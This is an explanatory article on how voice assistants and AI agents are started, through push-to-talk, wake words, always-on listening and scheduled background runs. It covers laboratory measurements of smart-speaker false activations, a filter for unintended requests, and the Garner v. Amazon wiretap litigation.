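# Explicit invocation and ambient operation as limits on what an AI agent may perceive and do

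## Three ways to start an assistant

A digital assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or Google's Gemini, is software that answers questions and carries out small tasks for a person, usually in reply to speech or typing. Newer versions increasingly work as AI agents, programs that can take several steps on someone's behalf, such as finding a date in an email and putting it in a calendar. An assistant usually starts by invocation, a person's deliberate request such as pressing a button or saying the assistant's name. It can also start when nobody has just asked it to, because of something it overhears or because a timer runs out.

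A household keeps its shopping list with an assistant and has run out of milk. Milk can get onto the list in four ways.

A push-to-talk assistant uses the microphone only while or after a person presses a control. For example, someone can press a microphone button and say "add milk to the shopping list". The Apple TV remote is an especially clear example, since Apple tells owners to hold the button down, make the request and let go.

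A person can also start an assistant by saying "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" to a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. "Alexa" is a wake word, a word or phrase that a device listens for continuously. When the device detects it, it treats the speech that follows as a request. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* give a nearly identical example with batteries.

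In the third version, nobody addresses the assistant. One person tells another over breakfast that they are out of milk, and the software hears this and updates the shopping list. *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices* (Malkin, Egelman and Wagner, 2019) describes a hypothetical app that does this silently so as not to interrupt the conversation. This is an example of always-on (or ambient) operation, the continuous capture and interpretation of sound, images or messages without a fresh request. When Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues asked people about such assistants for *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (2019), they had to describe an imaginary one because nobody sold any. Apple has since built Siri Recap, which takes notes on a watch wearer's conversations through the day. It reached developers as a test version in November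 2026, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026).

A background run is a turn of work that an agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, with no new message from the user. It doesn't need a microphone. For example, at two in the morning an agent might go through the household's messages, find one from the evening before about the empty milk carton, and add milk to the shopping list. The schedule may come from a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals. Amazon's speakers already offer something similar but more limited. An owner can set up a Routine, a chain of automated actions, that starts when the device detects a sound such as snoring or coughing during hours the owner has picked.

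Always-on operation and background runs can overlap, because "always-on" describes how much an assistant takes in and "background run" describes how a piece of work begins. An overheard remark, for example, may well start a background run.

### Listening and recording

A wake-word speaker has to keep its microphone on to detect the wake word. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, who study accidental activations, describe the device as analyzing every sound around it before it uploads anything. It is therefore always listening, but because of how the detection works, this doesn't mean it is always recording.

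The microphone feeds a short stretch of sound into memory on the device. Software there compares the sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and if the two do not match, new sound overwrites the old. Gray (2016), in *Always On*, a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, wrote that this cycle lasts a few seconds. Gray traced the technique to low-power chips that manufacturers began to add around 2008, which let a device examine sound constantly without draining its battery. Google similarly says that its assistant, in standby, processes snippets of a few seconds and neither saves nor sends them unless it detects an activation.

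Once the pattern matches, the device signals that it is active and starts sending sound to the maker's servers. According to Malkin and colleagues, the device usually records until the speaker pauses or a time limit passes. The servers then turn the speech into text, identify the type of request (a change to a list) and fill in the details (the item is milk).

While the sound streams to Amazon, a more powerful detector on the company's servers checks again for the wake word, and the stream ends if it finds none. By the time the servers catch a mistake, however, some sound has already left the house. Amazon calls such a mistake a "false wake". The broader term is misactivation, an activation that occurs although nobody invoked the assistant. Makers cannot eliminate misactivations just by making the detector stricter, since it would presumably also miss more real requests. Google leaves part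 of that choice to owners, who can adjust how sensitive their speakers are to the activation phrase.

In 2015, Gray recounts, privacy advocates complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Samsung's televisions were "always on", and Samsung replied that the sets recorded and transmitted speech only when the user pressed a button on the remote. Gray thought the label misleading for most devices with microphones and proposed classing them as manually activated, speech activated or always on. Gray reserved "always on" for devices that transmit constantly, such as baby monitors and security cameras. FPF's *New Infographic* (2017) later renamed the speech-activated category "always ready", which better describes a device listening for its name.

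Both of those schemes reserve "always on" for devices that transmit all the time. That made sense when speech recognition mostly needed a remote server, but it works less well for a device that can interpret speech by itself. Siri Recap, by Apple's account, stores no audio, but it still produces a summary of the conversation. It is more useful to classify the designs by what they interpret. A wake-word device senses continuously but should send and interpret only what follows the wake word, while an always-on assistant interprets whatever it can hear. In either case, the household has to trust the maker about much of this, because a microphone looks the same from the outside however the software uses it.

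### Perceiving, keeping and acting

Agent authority means what an agent may perceive, keep and do on someone's behalf. An agent perceives when it takes in and interprets sound, images, messages or account data. What it keeps is anything that remains afterwards, such as a recording, a transcript, a summary or an entry on a list. It acts when it changes something in the world, from adding milk to a shopping list to ordering it.

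All four versions of the milk request add the same line to the same list, but they require very different amounts of authority. The spoken request requires the assistant to listen for a few seconds. The overheard version requires it to listen throughout breakfast, and probably through many breakfasts at which nobody mentions milk. The nightly check requires access to everyone's messages and a standing permission, which someone gives once, in advance, to cover later actions.

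Products already treat the parts of this authority separately, though not very consistently, as their rules for keeping data show. If an Amazon customer chooses not to save voice recordings, the company deletes the audio once it has processed the request but keeps the text transcript for 30 days after the customer's last interaction in that chat. Deleting the transcript leaves the shopping list in place, which is sensible, since the list is what the person wanted. Apple stores Siri requests for six months under a random identifier instead of the owner's account, according to its Apple Watch Ultra guide. Users can't tell which of these arrangements applies just from saying an assistant's name.

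Some limits apply to what an assistant may do after it has been woken. Amazon allows voice purchases by default, but customers can require a spoken code for each order. The wake word still lets someone make a request, but they can't buy anything without the code.

Gemini Live, Google's mode for longer conversations on its home speakers and displays, may separate listening from acting more clearly than any other current product. A person starts it by saying "Hey Google, let's chat" and can then talk back and forth without repeating the wake word, because the device listens for up to 15 seconds after each answer. But the chat cannot switch on a light, edit a calendar or change a list. To add milk to a list, the person has to say "Hey Google" again, and the device stops the chat to carry out the command.

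The ordinary microphone permission that a phone app requests is too coarse for distinctions like these. Malkin and colleagues point out that granting it to Siri or Alexa doesn't limit what the assistant might hear or how it will use the data. They wanted controls based on the content of speech, so that a cooking app, for example, would receive only speech about recipes.

### The jobs of an invocation

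An invocation starts or widens the device's sensing, signals that a person wants something, and lets people nearby know that the device is active. Saying "Alexa" in a kitchen serves all three functions at once, which is probably why designers and users could go so long without distinguishing them.

| Mode | What starts the sensing | What signals a wish | What tells people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
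| Push-to-talk | The press | The press, then the request | The sight of someone pressing and talking; perhaps a light or tone |
| Wake word | The microphone already runs; the word starts sending and interpreting | The name, then the request | The name itself, if they are in earshot, then a light or tone |
| Always-on | A setting, perhaps months old | An inference from what people say | An indicator, if there is one, or the owner |
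| Background run | A clock or an event | Instructions from an earlier day | Often nothing |

When a person says an assistant's name and then makes a request, the name shows that the words are for the assistant, and the request shows what the person wants. Without the name, software has to guess at both. Someone who says "We're out of milk" may want milk on the list, may intend to buy some on the way home, or may be complaining about whoever finished the carton. Malkin and colleagues describe the move to passive listening as a shift from opting in to opting out. People used to choose each interaction by addressing the assistant, but passive listening collects data by default, and people have to work out how to block it. Similarly, Tabassum and colleagues say that people who use a wake word actively control when the device is on, and are likely to feel less in control of a private space where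 it listens passively.

Notice matters most to bystanders, the people within range of a device who neither own it nor invoked it. A spoken wake word alerts them by itself, but when the trigger is a quieter gesture, the maker has to add a signal. Apple's Live Rewind shows a watch wearer the last 15 seconds of nearby speech as text after a double press. To alert people nearby, Apple added a chime that sounds even when the watch is on silent. The chime is a courtesy, but people hear it only after they have said the words.

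Notifying the owner also helps them catch mistakes. When an assistant says aloud that it has added milk, anyone who did not want milk can object. Malkin and colleagues observe that it is harder for an app to provide such feedback if it acts in the background or gives no response, especially if it listens passively. Without that feedback, the household may not discover the error until someone is at the shop.

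### Designs in between

Makers' documents from 2026 describe several designs that relax the requirement for explicit invocation without removing it. With Continued Conversation, a Google speaker listens for about ten seconds after an answer, so the user can ask a follow-up question or give another command without repeating the wake word. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, which announced the feature for Gemini in April, says that once enabled it works for everyone in the house, including guests. Amazon turns on its equivalent, Follow Up Mode, when a customer joins Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, and warns that the device may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up.

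Gaze can also replace the name. Google's Look and Talk, available only on the Nest Hub Max display, starts the assistant when a person who has set up the feature looks at the camera from within five feet. It plays no start or end sound, so dots on the screen show what the assistant is doing. The wearer of an Apple Watch Ultra can raise a wrist and speak. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a person can hold an iPhone's side button and then make a request, but the phone can also listen for "Siri", so whether it counts as a push-to-talk or a wake-word device depends on its settings.

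These gestures are weaker evidence than a spoken name that someone wants to use the assistant. People raise their wrists to check the time and look at screens for many reasons, so the software has to combine the gesture with speech before it can infer much. The position of the name can also matter. Malkin and colleagues discuss requests in which it comes last, as in "can you turn on the lights, please, Alexa?" To act on that request, a device needs the words spoken before the name, which an ordinary wake-word design would have discarded.

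The question is which parts of an agent's authority should depend on an invocation. If all of them do, the assistant can never act on the overheard remark or run the nightly check, even if the household would find these useful. Without any such requirement, the agent's authority rests entirely on a setting that one member of the household accepted when the device was set up. An intermediate rule might let the agent perceive without an invocation but require one before it acts, or let it add milk unasked but require a request before it spends money. The nightly check is difficult for any such rule because nobody is awake at two in the morning to invoke the agent. Limiting what it does at that hour requires either an invocation given in advance or some other kind of control.

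## Laboratory tests of false activations

Any rule that gives an agent more authority after an invocation depends on the device recognizing invocations correctly. Around 2020, two research teams measured how often smart speakers activated by mistake by playing them hundreds of hours of recorded speech. The speakers are now old and their makers have since changed the software, so the counts reflect how they performed then. The studies are still worth reading closely because later papers mostly test single detectors or filters instead of the speakers people buy.

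### How an Echo detects its wake word

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. They gained full control of the device and extracted the keys to its encrypted traffic, so they could see what its detector computed and what the device sent to Amazon.

The detector is a small speech-recognition program that knows only a handful of words. Owners could choose between four wake words ("Alexa", "Computer", "Echo" and "Amazon"), and the model for "Computer" took up less than two megabytes. Even so, detection used about half of the processor's time. As sound comes in, the program gives it a score between 0 and 1, which expresses how certain it is that the wake word was there. What happens next depends on the score:

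- Below 0.1, the Echo ignores the sound.
- Between 0.1 and 0.57, the software classes the sound as a "near miss". The light stays off and nothing goes to Amazon.
- Above 0.57, the Echo accepts the sound as its wake word, turns on its light and starts sending audio.

While the speaker is playing music or is on a call, the threshold for acceptance drops to 0.43.

The audio an Echo sends starts about half a second before the wake word, and the Echo also sends the word's position in the stream. If the second check, on Amazon's servers, fails, the stream stops within one or two seconds, but at least that much audio has already been uploaded. If a false activation passes both the Echo's check and the server's, the Echo can easily upload ten seconds or more.

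Amazon added the check on its servers in May 2017, and the team found that Apple, Google and Microsoft had similar checks. The team also tested whether the light was reliable, and found that the Echo sent sound from its microphone only while the light was on. Traffic from the other brands fitted the same pattern, except that Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload near misses without lighting up.

Neither detector can do much about an advertisement in which an actor says "Alexa". For these, Amazon uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of particular recordings. Before it starts streaming, the Echo compares the sound with a list of 50 fingerprints stored on the device, and the servers check a longer list. Amazon added about 40 fingerprints to the local list each week, mostly for its own current commercials. If someone says the name on live television, many devices send the same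 fingerprint at once, and the servers signal them all to stop. The technique wasn't very precise, because the Echo also reported matches with commercials that were not on its list. It also sent Amazon a record of the matches, which the team worried could reveal what a household watches.

*The Reason Your Amazon Alexa Devices Are Always Listening* (McClure, 2026) still describes the same basic design, but the thresholds come from one speaker with firmware from October 2019, and Amazon can change them with any update.

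### Moving the threshold

Suppose someone calls "Alexa" from the next room, and the detector scores it at 0.5 because the sound is faint. A television character then says "a lesson", one of the phrases that falsely activated the Echo in the team's tests, and this also scores 0.5. No threshold would separate the two sounds. At 0.57, the speaker ignores both, so the television doesn't start a recording, but the owner has to repeat the request. At 0.43, the speaker accepts both.

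The lower threshold during music is therefore risky. It helps an owner who has to call out over a song, but presumably also lets more lyrics and background talk activate the device.

Engineers deal with the trade-off by setting a rate for one kind of error and comparing detectors on the other. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares how many requests detectors miss when each is set to produce 0.1 false alarms an hour. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows up to 0.5 false alarms an hour and picks the threshold that misses the fewest requests within that limit. Researchers chose both numbers for tests, and the fivefold gap between them suggests that researchers have not agreed on how many false alarms are acceptable.

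A cleaner signal can improve detection without a change of threshold. When noise was ten decibels louder than the speech, the detector in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* missed 26.7% of requests using the source microphone's signal and 0.1% after noise cancellation. When noise was fifteen decibels louder, it missed 71.2% using the source signal and 2.8% after cancellation.

### Counts from 24-hour samples

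Schönherr and colleagues then tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. They put the devices in a soundproof chamber, about a meter from a loudspeaker, and fixed a light sensor over each device's indicator light. For the English tests, they played 24 hours each of five television shows, four news programs, three collections of people reading aloud and one set of dinner party recordings.

The researchers played each sample twice and noted every time a speaker lit up. They then replayed the ten seconds around each event ten more times, and kept the event only if the speaker reacted again at least once. Two reviewers then checked the clips and removed any in which someone had said the wake word or a similar word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

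| Speaker and wake word | Misactivations in 12 samples (288 hours) | Per hour | Misactivations at dinner parties (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman Kardon Invoke, "Cortana" | 197 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Echo Dot, "Alexa" | 99 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Echo Dot, "Computer" | 77 | 0.27 | 3 |
| Echo Dot, "Amazon" | 57 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Echo Dot, "Echo" | 43 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Google Home Mini, "OK/Hey Google" | 16 | 0.06 | 7 |
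| Apple HomePod, "Hey Siri" | 8 | 0.03 | 1 |

The main counts come from the paper's text and exclude the dinner parties. Adding the last column gives the slightly higher totals in the paper's table, such as 100 for "Alexa" and 23 for Google. The hourly rates are the counts divided by 288.

The dinner parties deserve more attention than their single row in the results, because they are the only sample of people talking in their own homes. The paper attributes the low total there to the smaller number of words, but this explanation holds mainly for "Cortana" and "Alexa". Google's speaker misactivated seven times in those 24 hours, compared with 16 times in the other 288, and "Amazon" also misactivated more often than usual. One day of recordings is limited evidence, but it suggests that a speaker's record with newsreaders and sitcoms may be a poor guide to how it behaves during conversation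 at home.

Most of the misactivations came from similar-sounding words, such as "commuter" for "Computer" or "a city" for "Hey Siri". Noise without speech or music caused none, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* activated "Alexa".

In the replay test, about three quarters of the misactivations on the Amazon and Google speakers recurred in at least four of the ten replays, while those on the Apple and Microsoft speakers recurred less reliably. The same recording can produce different results because the device cuts the sound into short frames, and the cuts fall in slightly different places each time. A sound that scores close to the threshold may therefore score above it in one replay and below it in another.

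For many of the wake words, the detector on the maker's servers also accepted about half of the misactivations. Microsoft's accepted only 8 of the 197 for "Cortana". If the one-half figure holds for "Alexa", around 50 of its 99 misactivations would have led to longer uploads, so the Cortana speaker probably didn't send the most conversation, even though it woke most often. The team couldn't inspect every company's servers, so they inferred the second acceptance mostly from whether the speaker's light stayed on for two seconds or more.

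### Words that resemble a wake word

The same team wanted to predict which words would fool a speaker without having to play it every television show. They wrote each word as a sequence of phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and calculated how much one sequence has to change to become another:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of sounds to substitute, delete and insert, N is the total number of sounds, and s, d and i are weights for the three kinds of change. To set the weights, the researchers played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and recorded which words woke a smart speaker. A refined version also accounted for which sounds changed, since replacing a vowel with another vowel should matter less than replacing it with a consonant.

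The final weights were 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and 0.24 for an insertion. A phrase that contains the right sounds therefore still scores as similar to the wake word when it has a few extra ones. In cross-validation, 32 of the 100 words closest to "Computer" woke the speaker. In transcripts of the dinner parties, the method found "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

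Schönherr and colleagues recommended two-word wake phrases, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. "Hey Cortana" had slightly fewer similar-sounding words than "Cortana" alone (38 against 45). "Echo" had only 23 despite being short, so how different a phrase sounds from common words seems to matter as well as its length.

Lists of this kind are easy to overinterpret, because even a phrase known to wake a device by mistake usually doesn't when an ordinary person says it. *LeakyPick* (2020) reports 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot listening for "Alexa". But in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, Siegert asked people to record the phrases that Schönherr and colleagues had found for Amazon's four wake words. Of 5,251 usable recordings by 76 people, 150 woke an Echo Dot, or just under 3%. Recordings with more varied pitch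 were more likely to wake it, while speaking speed made no clear difference.

### Television in two countries

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) used only television in *When Speakers Are All Ears*. They played 134 hours of audio from 12 Netflix shows, containing just over a million words, to seven speakers in the United States and six in the United Kingdom, where the Invoke was not on sale. They played everything twice in each country, for a total of 536 hours.

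The team looked for misactivations in three ways:

- A camera filmed the speakers to see when they lit up.
- Amazon's and Google's online logs showed which activations the companies had recorded.
- A router measured how much data each speaker sent, since streaming audio usually produces a burst of traffic.

For the traffic method, they measured each speaker's largest burst when idle and its smallest burst when someone asked it a question, and set a threshold halfway between the two. This failed for the HomePod, whose idle bursts were larger than some of those it sent when asked a question, so the main results rely on the camera. On the Amazon and Google speakers, the camera and log matched for at least 96% of misactivations. Four times a speaker lit up with no entry in the log, and in three of these cases the traffic showed that it had sent audio. An owner who checks the log may therefore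 miss a few misactivations.

The paper's headline figure is a maximum of 0.95 misactivations an hour. That rate comes from a single case, a second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during 11 hours of *Riverdale*, and represents only about ten misactivations. The same Echo Dot misactivated 53 times over all 12 shows. The Invoke had the highest total in the US, with 54 misactivations in 134 hours, or about 0.4 an hour.

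Even 0.4 is somewhat high as an hourly rate, because the team merged the two rounds and counted each distinct event once, even if it happened in both. If every event had happened in only one round, the Invoke would have misactivated 54 times in 268 hours, or 0.2 times an hour. The rate for a single playing must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

Many of the misactivations were hard to reproduce. The team replayed the relevant parts of the shows ten more times (only twice for the Invoke, because of a service outage), and most misactivations on every device occurred in less than a quarter of all runs. Google's speaker was the most consistent, but only about a fifth of its misactivations occurred in more than three quarters of the runs. On the Echo Dots, some sounds that had activated the device in November 2019 no longer did so in February 2020. Dubois and colleagues suspect that Amazon was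 adapting its detection to the sounds the devices picked up, but they could not confirm this.

The US and UK results had little in common either. For most Amazon devices, no misactivation occurred in both countries, and the largest overlap was five, on Google's speaker. Nearly every speaker did worse in the US. Different voice models for British speech could explain this, but the rooms also differed.

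Most misactivations were short, with a median of four seconds or less. On the HomePod, however, one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. Unintended recordings have also led to lawsuits.

Some of the triggers looked nothing like the wake word in writing. Speakers set to "Computer" reacted to "going camping", and those set to "Alexa" reacted to sentences beginning with "I", such as "I messed up". When the researchers read the captions aloud, the speakers often didn't react. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, produced the most misactivations per word, and heavy accents and mumbling also seemed to make them more likely. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who speak another language at home may get more unwanted recordings than the averages suggest. The detectors usually ignored a wake word that wasn't a request, and "Computer"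 woke a speaker only 12 of the 60 times it appeared in the captions.

In July 2020, after improving its analysis, the team replaced the preliminary results on its web page, Mon(IoT)r Lab's *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), with these findings. Earlier press reports may contain different numbers.

### Why the HomePod's results differ

The HomePod had one of the worst records in this study, with 51 misactivations in the US, but the best record of the English-language speakers tested by Schönherr and colleagues, with 8. Its hourly rates in the two studies differ more than tenfold. The difference is larger for television alone, because Schönherr and colleagues counted only two HomePod misactivations in 120 hours of shows.

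Part of the explanation is that the teams counted different events. Schönherr and colleagues discarded every event that failed to recur in ten replays, and the HomePod's events recurred less reliably than those of the Amazon and Google speakers. Dubois and colleagues kept events that happened only once.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Dubois and colleagues list all the misactivations that occurred in at least three of their runs, 19 of which came from the HomePod. Counting only those 19 still gives 0.14 misactivations an hour, roughly eight times the rate for television in the other study.

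Another difference is that Schönherr and colleagues excluded words related to the wake word, while Dubois and colleagues excluded only the exact phrase, so "Siri" without "Hey" would have counted as a misactivation. This doesn't explain the 19 repeatable events, since "Siri" doesn't appear in any of their captions. The remaining possible explanations are the choice of shows, the volume, the acoustics of a cabinet compared with a soundproof chamber, and probably the software version. The two papers don't provide enough information to separate the effects of these factors.

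As with the HomePod, the two studies disagree about Amazon's wake words. "Alexa" had more misactivations than Amazon's other wake words in one study and was among those with the fewest in the other, while "Echo" showed the reverse pattern. Neither study is therefore a sound basis for choosing which brand to buy. Both found that every English-language smart speaker they tested misactivated, at rates between one an hour in the worst case and one every day or two of continuous speech.

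### The share of activations nobody intended

An hourly rate doesn't tell a household how much to read into any one activation. For that, one also has to know how often people really use the assistant. If a speaker misactivates r times per hour of speech, hears h hours of speech a day and receives R real requests, then the share of activations that nobody intended is

share = (r × h) / (R + r × h)

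Suppose a household makes 10 requests a day and its smart speaker picks up four hours of speech, including television. At 0.4 misactivations an hour, the speaker activates by mistake 1.6 times a day, so about 14% of its activations (1.6 of 11.6) are mistakes. At 0.028 an hour, the HomePod's rate in the study by Schönherr and colleagues, it activates by mistake about once every nine days, and roughly 1% of activations are mistakes.

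An estimate of ten requests a day may be too high. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes 15 smart speakers in older people's homes for four weeks each, with 2,552 exchanges in total, or about six per speaker per day.

| Misactivations per hour of speech | Per year | Share with 10 requests a day | Share with 6 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
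| 0.4 | 584 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 292 | 7% | 12% |
| 0.028 | 41 | 1% | 2% |

The share of activations that are unintended rises as people use the assistant less. If nobody has talked to a speaker for weeks, all of its activations in that time are unintended, which is uncomfortable because its owners have probably also stopped thinking about it.

This calculation is only illustrative, because neither study measured a household, the rates come from 2019 and 2020, and the dinner-party results show that living rooms don't sound like television. Still, it shows that the same wake word can be strong evidence of a request in one home and noticeably weaker evidence in another, which matters for how much an activation should permit.

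### Filtering after transcription

An assistant can still decline to act on a misactivation that the detectors miss. Schönherr and colleagues suggested a speaker that transcribes speech on the device and contacts the servers only after finding what looks like a command. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, September 2026) takes up part of this idea. It describes a filter, built at Samsung Research America, that runs after the wake word and transcription but before the assistant responds.

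It works in four steps:

1. The system collects the transcript, features of the sound such as pitch and background noise, and context such as which app is open.
2. A large language model uses these to judge whether the activation was unintended, and gives a confidence score.
3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the assistant stays silent.
4. The system then looks at what the user does next. Saying "stop" suggests that it answered when it shouldn't have, and repeating the request suggests that it wrongly ignored one.

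The system uses these reactions to write short descriptions of the conditions in which it makes mistakes, and adds them to the model's instructions the next time. It stores the descriptions on the device and keeps no audio or full transcripts for this purpose.

The researchers tested this memory on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant. Human annotators had labeled 2,358 of them as intended and 1,309 as unintended. The researchers compared the language model alone with the same model plus the memory. The last column below covers the 2,258 intended requests that had some problem, such as background noise or a cut-off recording.

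| Confidence needed to stay silent | Unintended activations stopped, without and with memory | Real but difficult requests suppressed, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% → 43% | 21% → 7% |
| 0.90 | 25% → 41% | 11% → 7% |
| 0.95 | 3% → 18% | 0.2% → 3% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the memory reduces both kinds of error, which is the paper's best result, but 59% of the unintended activations still get through. At 0.85, the model lets more of them through with the memory than without it, which raises the overall error rate on clean recordings from 42% to 53%. This stage has the same trade-off as the wake-word detector before it, but with a different threshold.

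The paper also reports a 54% reduction in errors, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tested the memory on 180 interactions that the model alone had judged wrongly. The error rate therefore started at 100%, and the memory lowered it to 46%. Those interactions came from separate sessions, but possibly from the same users whose reactions had shaped the memory, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a new customer. The researchers call the study preliminary.

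The mix of the sample is a more serious problem for applying these results to homes. About 36% of its interactions were unintended, and nothing in the paper indicates that the share in households is close to that. *Reject or Not?* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the appliance maker Midea, labels 11,913 queries based on manufacturers' logs and marks only 595 of them, or 5%, as ones an assistant should reject. Many of those were unreasonable commands that people did address to the device, such as setting the air conditioner to 40°C. Only 30 of the 595 were people talking to each other or to themselves.

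The mix of real requests and misactivations matters because a filter can both let misactivations through and block real requests. If the filter performed as it did in the test, at a threshold of 0.90, it would stop about 0.65 misactivations a day in the household with 10 requests and 1.6 misactivations a day. It would also block 0.2 real requests a day (2%) if the audio is clean, and up to 0.65 (6.5%) if all of it is difficult. In the worst case, it would block as many real requests as misactivations. At the lower rate of 0.028 misactivations an hour, the filter would stop one misactivation roughly every three weeks but block at least one real request every five days, so most people would probably turn it off.

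A filter at this stage also doesn't limit what the assistant perceives, because the system captures and transcribes the speech before the filter rejects it. The filter can keep a remark on television from adding milk to the shopping list, but the remark may still be in a log.

### The Home Mini's faulty touch panel

A button does not necessarily prevent false activations. In October 2017, Google gave away its new Home Mini speaker at a launch event in San Francisco. People could start a request by saying "OK Google" or by holding a finger on the top of the speaker. Artem Russakovskii of the website Android Police took one home and put it in his bathroom.

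In an account that Zeus News reproduces, he wrote that two days later he turned on a television near the Mini, and the Mini kept waking up and trying to answer. He opened his Google activity log and found thousands of recordings. The Mini had been waking thousands of times a day, recording the sound around it and sending it to Google, usually with only a brief flash of its lights. Knocking on the wall was enough to set it off. His other seven speakers had reacted to a wrong word or noise only once or twice every few days, as far as he had noticed.

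The touch panel caused the recordings by registering "phantom" touches. The microphone and the wake-word detector were not involved, but the log listed the wake word as the trigger for every recording, so it would have misled anyone who relied on it to find the fault.

Google collected the speaker the same evening and released an update the next day that disabled the long press. It acknowledged the problem (Fortune, 2017), said that it affected a small number of units from its launch events, and deleted the recordings that the phantom touches had produced. On October 11, Android Police (2017) reported that Google was permanently removing the touch controls on top of the Mini. An update in December let users pause music and silence alarms again by pressing the side, but according to MacRumors (2017) touch still couldn't start a voice request.

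Google fixed the fault by removing the button and keeping the wake word. That was reasonable for a device that most people already used by voice, but a speaker with only push-to-talk would have had no other way to be activated. The case also shows that a recorded press doesn't prove that someone pressed the button, because the software only receives a signal from a sensor, and a broken sensor can send that signal repeatedly when no one is touching it.

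A hardware defect in a few early units doesn't show that buttons are as unreliable as wake words. People also press working buttons by accident, and Google lists accidental manual activation, along with similar-sounding noises, as a reason its assistant may start unintentionally. Neither laboratory study counted button presses, so there is no hourly rate for buttons to compare with the rates for wake words.

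## Court cases over recordings nobody asked for

The laboratory teams had to infer what a company did after a misactivation from lights and network traffic. People who sue a company can demand its internal documents, so court records contain figures that outside researchers can't measure. In September 2024, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, a federal judge ordered Amazon to hand over again documents it had taken back, and scolded it for "improperly" hiding business records behind attorney-client privilege. Judges also have to decide the legal question of what a person permits by saying "Alexa".

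### The claims in Garner v. Amazon

Kaeli Garner sued Amazon in June 2021, and others joined the case. Some plaintiffs had registered an Alexa device to their own Amazon account, while others lived with someone who had. Both groups accused Amazon of misleading people about how it collected, used and kept recordings. The unregistered users also sued under federal and state wiretap laws, which restrict the interception and recording of other people's communications.

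The registered users had also brought wiretap claims, but Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed them in May 2022. He found that the users had consented in advance to the interception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022).

Lasnik set out most of his reasoning on the remaining claims in the *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington on March 31, 2026. Amazon had asked for summary judgment, which means winning without a trial because the two sides have no real dispute about the important facts. A judge considering such a request must read the evidence in the way most favorable to the other side, here the plaintiffs. Several statements in the order are therefore assumptions Lasnik made to test a legal argument, and a jury could still reject them.

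### Speaking to Alexa on purpose

The federal Wiretap Act lets a party to a communication record it. Lasnik had already ruled that Amazon is a party to deliberate requests. Someone who says "Alexa, add milk to my shopping list" is talking to Amazon, much as a caller is talking to the shop that answers, so Amazon doesn't unlawfully intercept the request by recording it.

Lasnik reached the same result under Washington's statute, relying on *State v. Townsend*. In that 2002 case, the state's supreme court held that a man who communicated by email and online chat had impliedly consented to the recording of his messages. Email works only if a computer stores a copy. Alexa can likewise carry out a spoken command only by recording it, so Lasnik held that intentionally using Alexa implies consent to being recorded.

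The plaintiffs tried to distinguish a recording made on the device from one streamed to Amazon's servers. Lasnik answered that the issue was whether a person had consented to the recording itself, not where Amazon made it or how it later stored or processed it. On this reading, an invocation permits the assistant to perceive the request, and the wiretap statute does not further limit what the company keeps. Any such limit has to come from consumer law, data-protection law or the company's own settings.

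### Why the claims over false wakes survived

This reasoning doesn't extend to a remark over breakfast that activates the smart speaker by mistake. The comparison with email fails there because the people at the table are talking to each other. Lasnik noted that they meant their words to stay within the household and used no technology to exchange them.

Amazon also argued that its terms of use bound everyone who used Alexa under a registered account. Lasnik disagreed, because using a device that someone else bought doesn't mean accepting the buyer's contract, and because the wiretap claims rest on statutes, not on Amazon's terms. Amazon's argument about agency, in which one person legally acts for another, was more successful. Michael McNealy had bought an Alexa device with his wife, let her register it for them both and asked her to program features for him, so her acceptance of the terms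 counted as his. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device, apparently without involving her. She had testified that she left technical matters to him, but Lasnik did not think this necessarily meant he could sign contracts for her.

Amazon then argued that Tesoriero had consented by using the device. She knew that it responded to a wake word, and she had created a voice profile so that it would handle her accent better. Lasnik found that none of this proved she knew it could record other conversations. She had never had to read Amazon's policies, and their existence "somewhere on the internet" did not mean she had consented.

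| Unregistered plaintiffs, as they described themselves | Who registered the device | Wiretap claims after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaeli Garner and Ronald Johnson | The court found that they had each registered one | Dismissed |
| Michael McNealy, New Hampshire | His wife, with his authority | Dismissed |
| Lorlie Tesoriero, Washington | Her husband | Federal claim over false wakes; state claim over false wakes before the lawsuit |
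| Ricky Babani, Florida | Someone else in the household | Federal claim over false wakes; Florida claim |
| Caron Watkins, Maryland | Someone else in the household | Federal claim over false wakes; Maryland claim |

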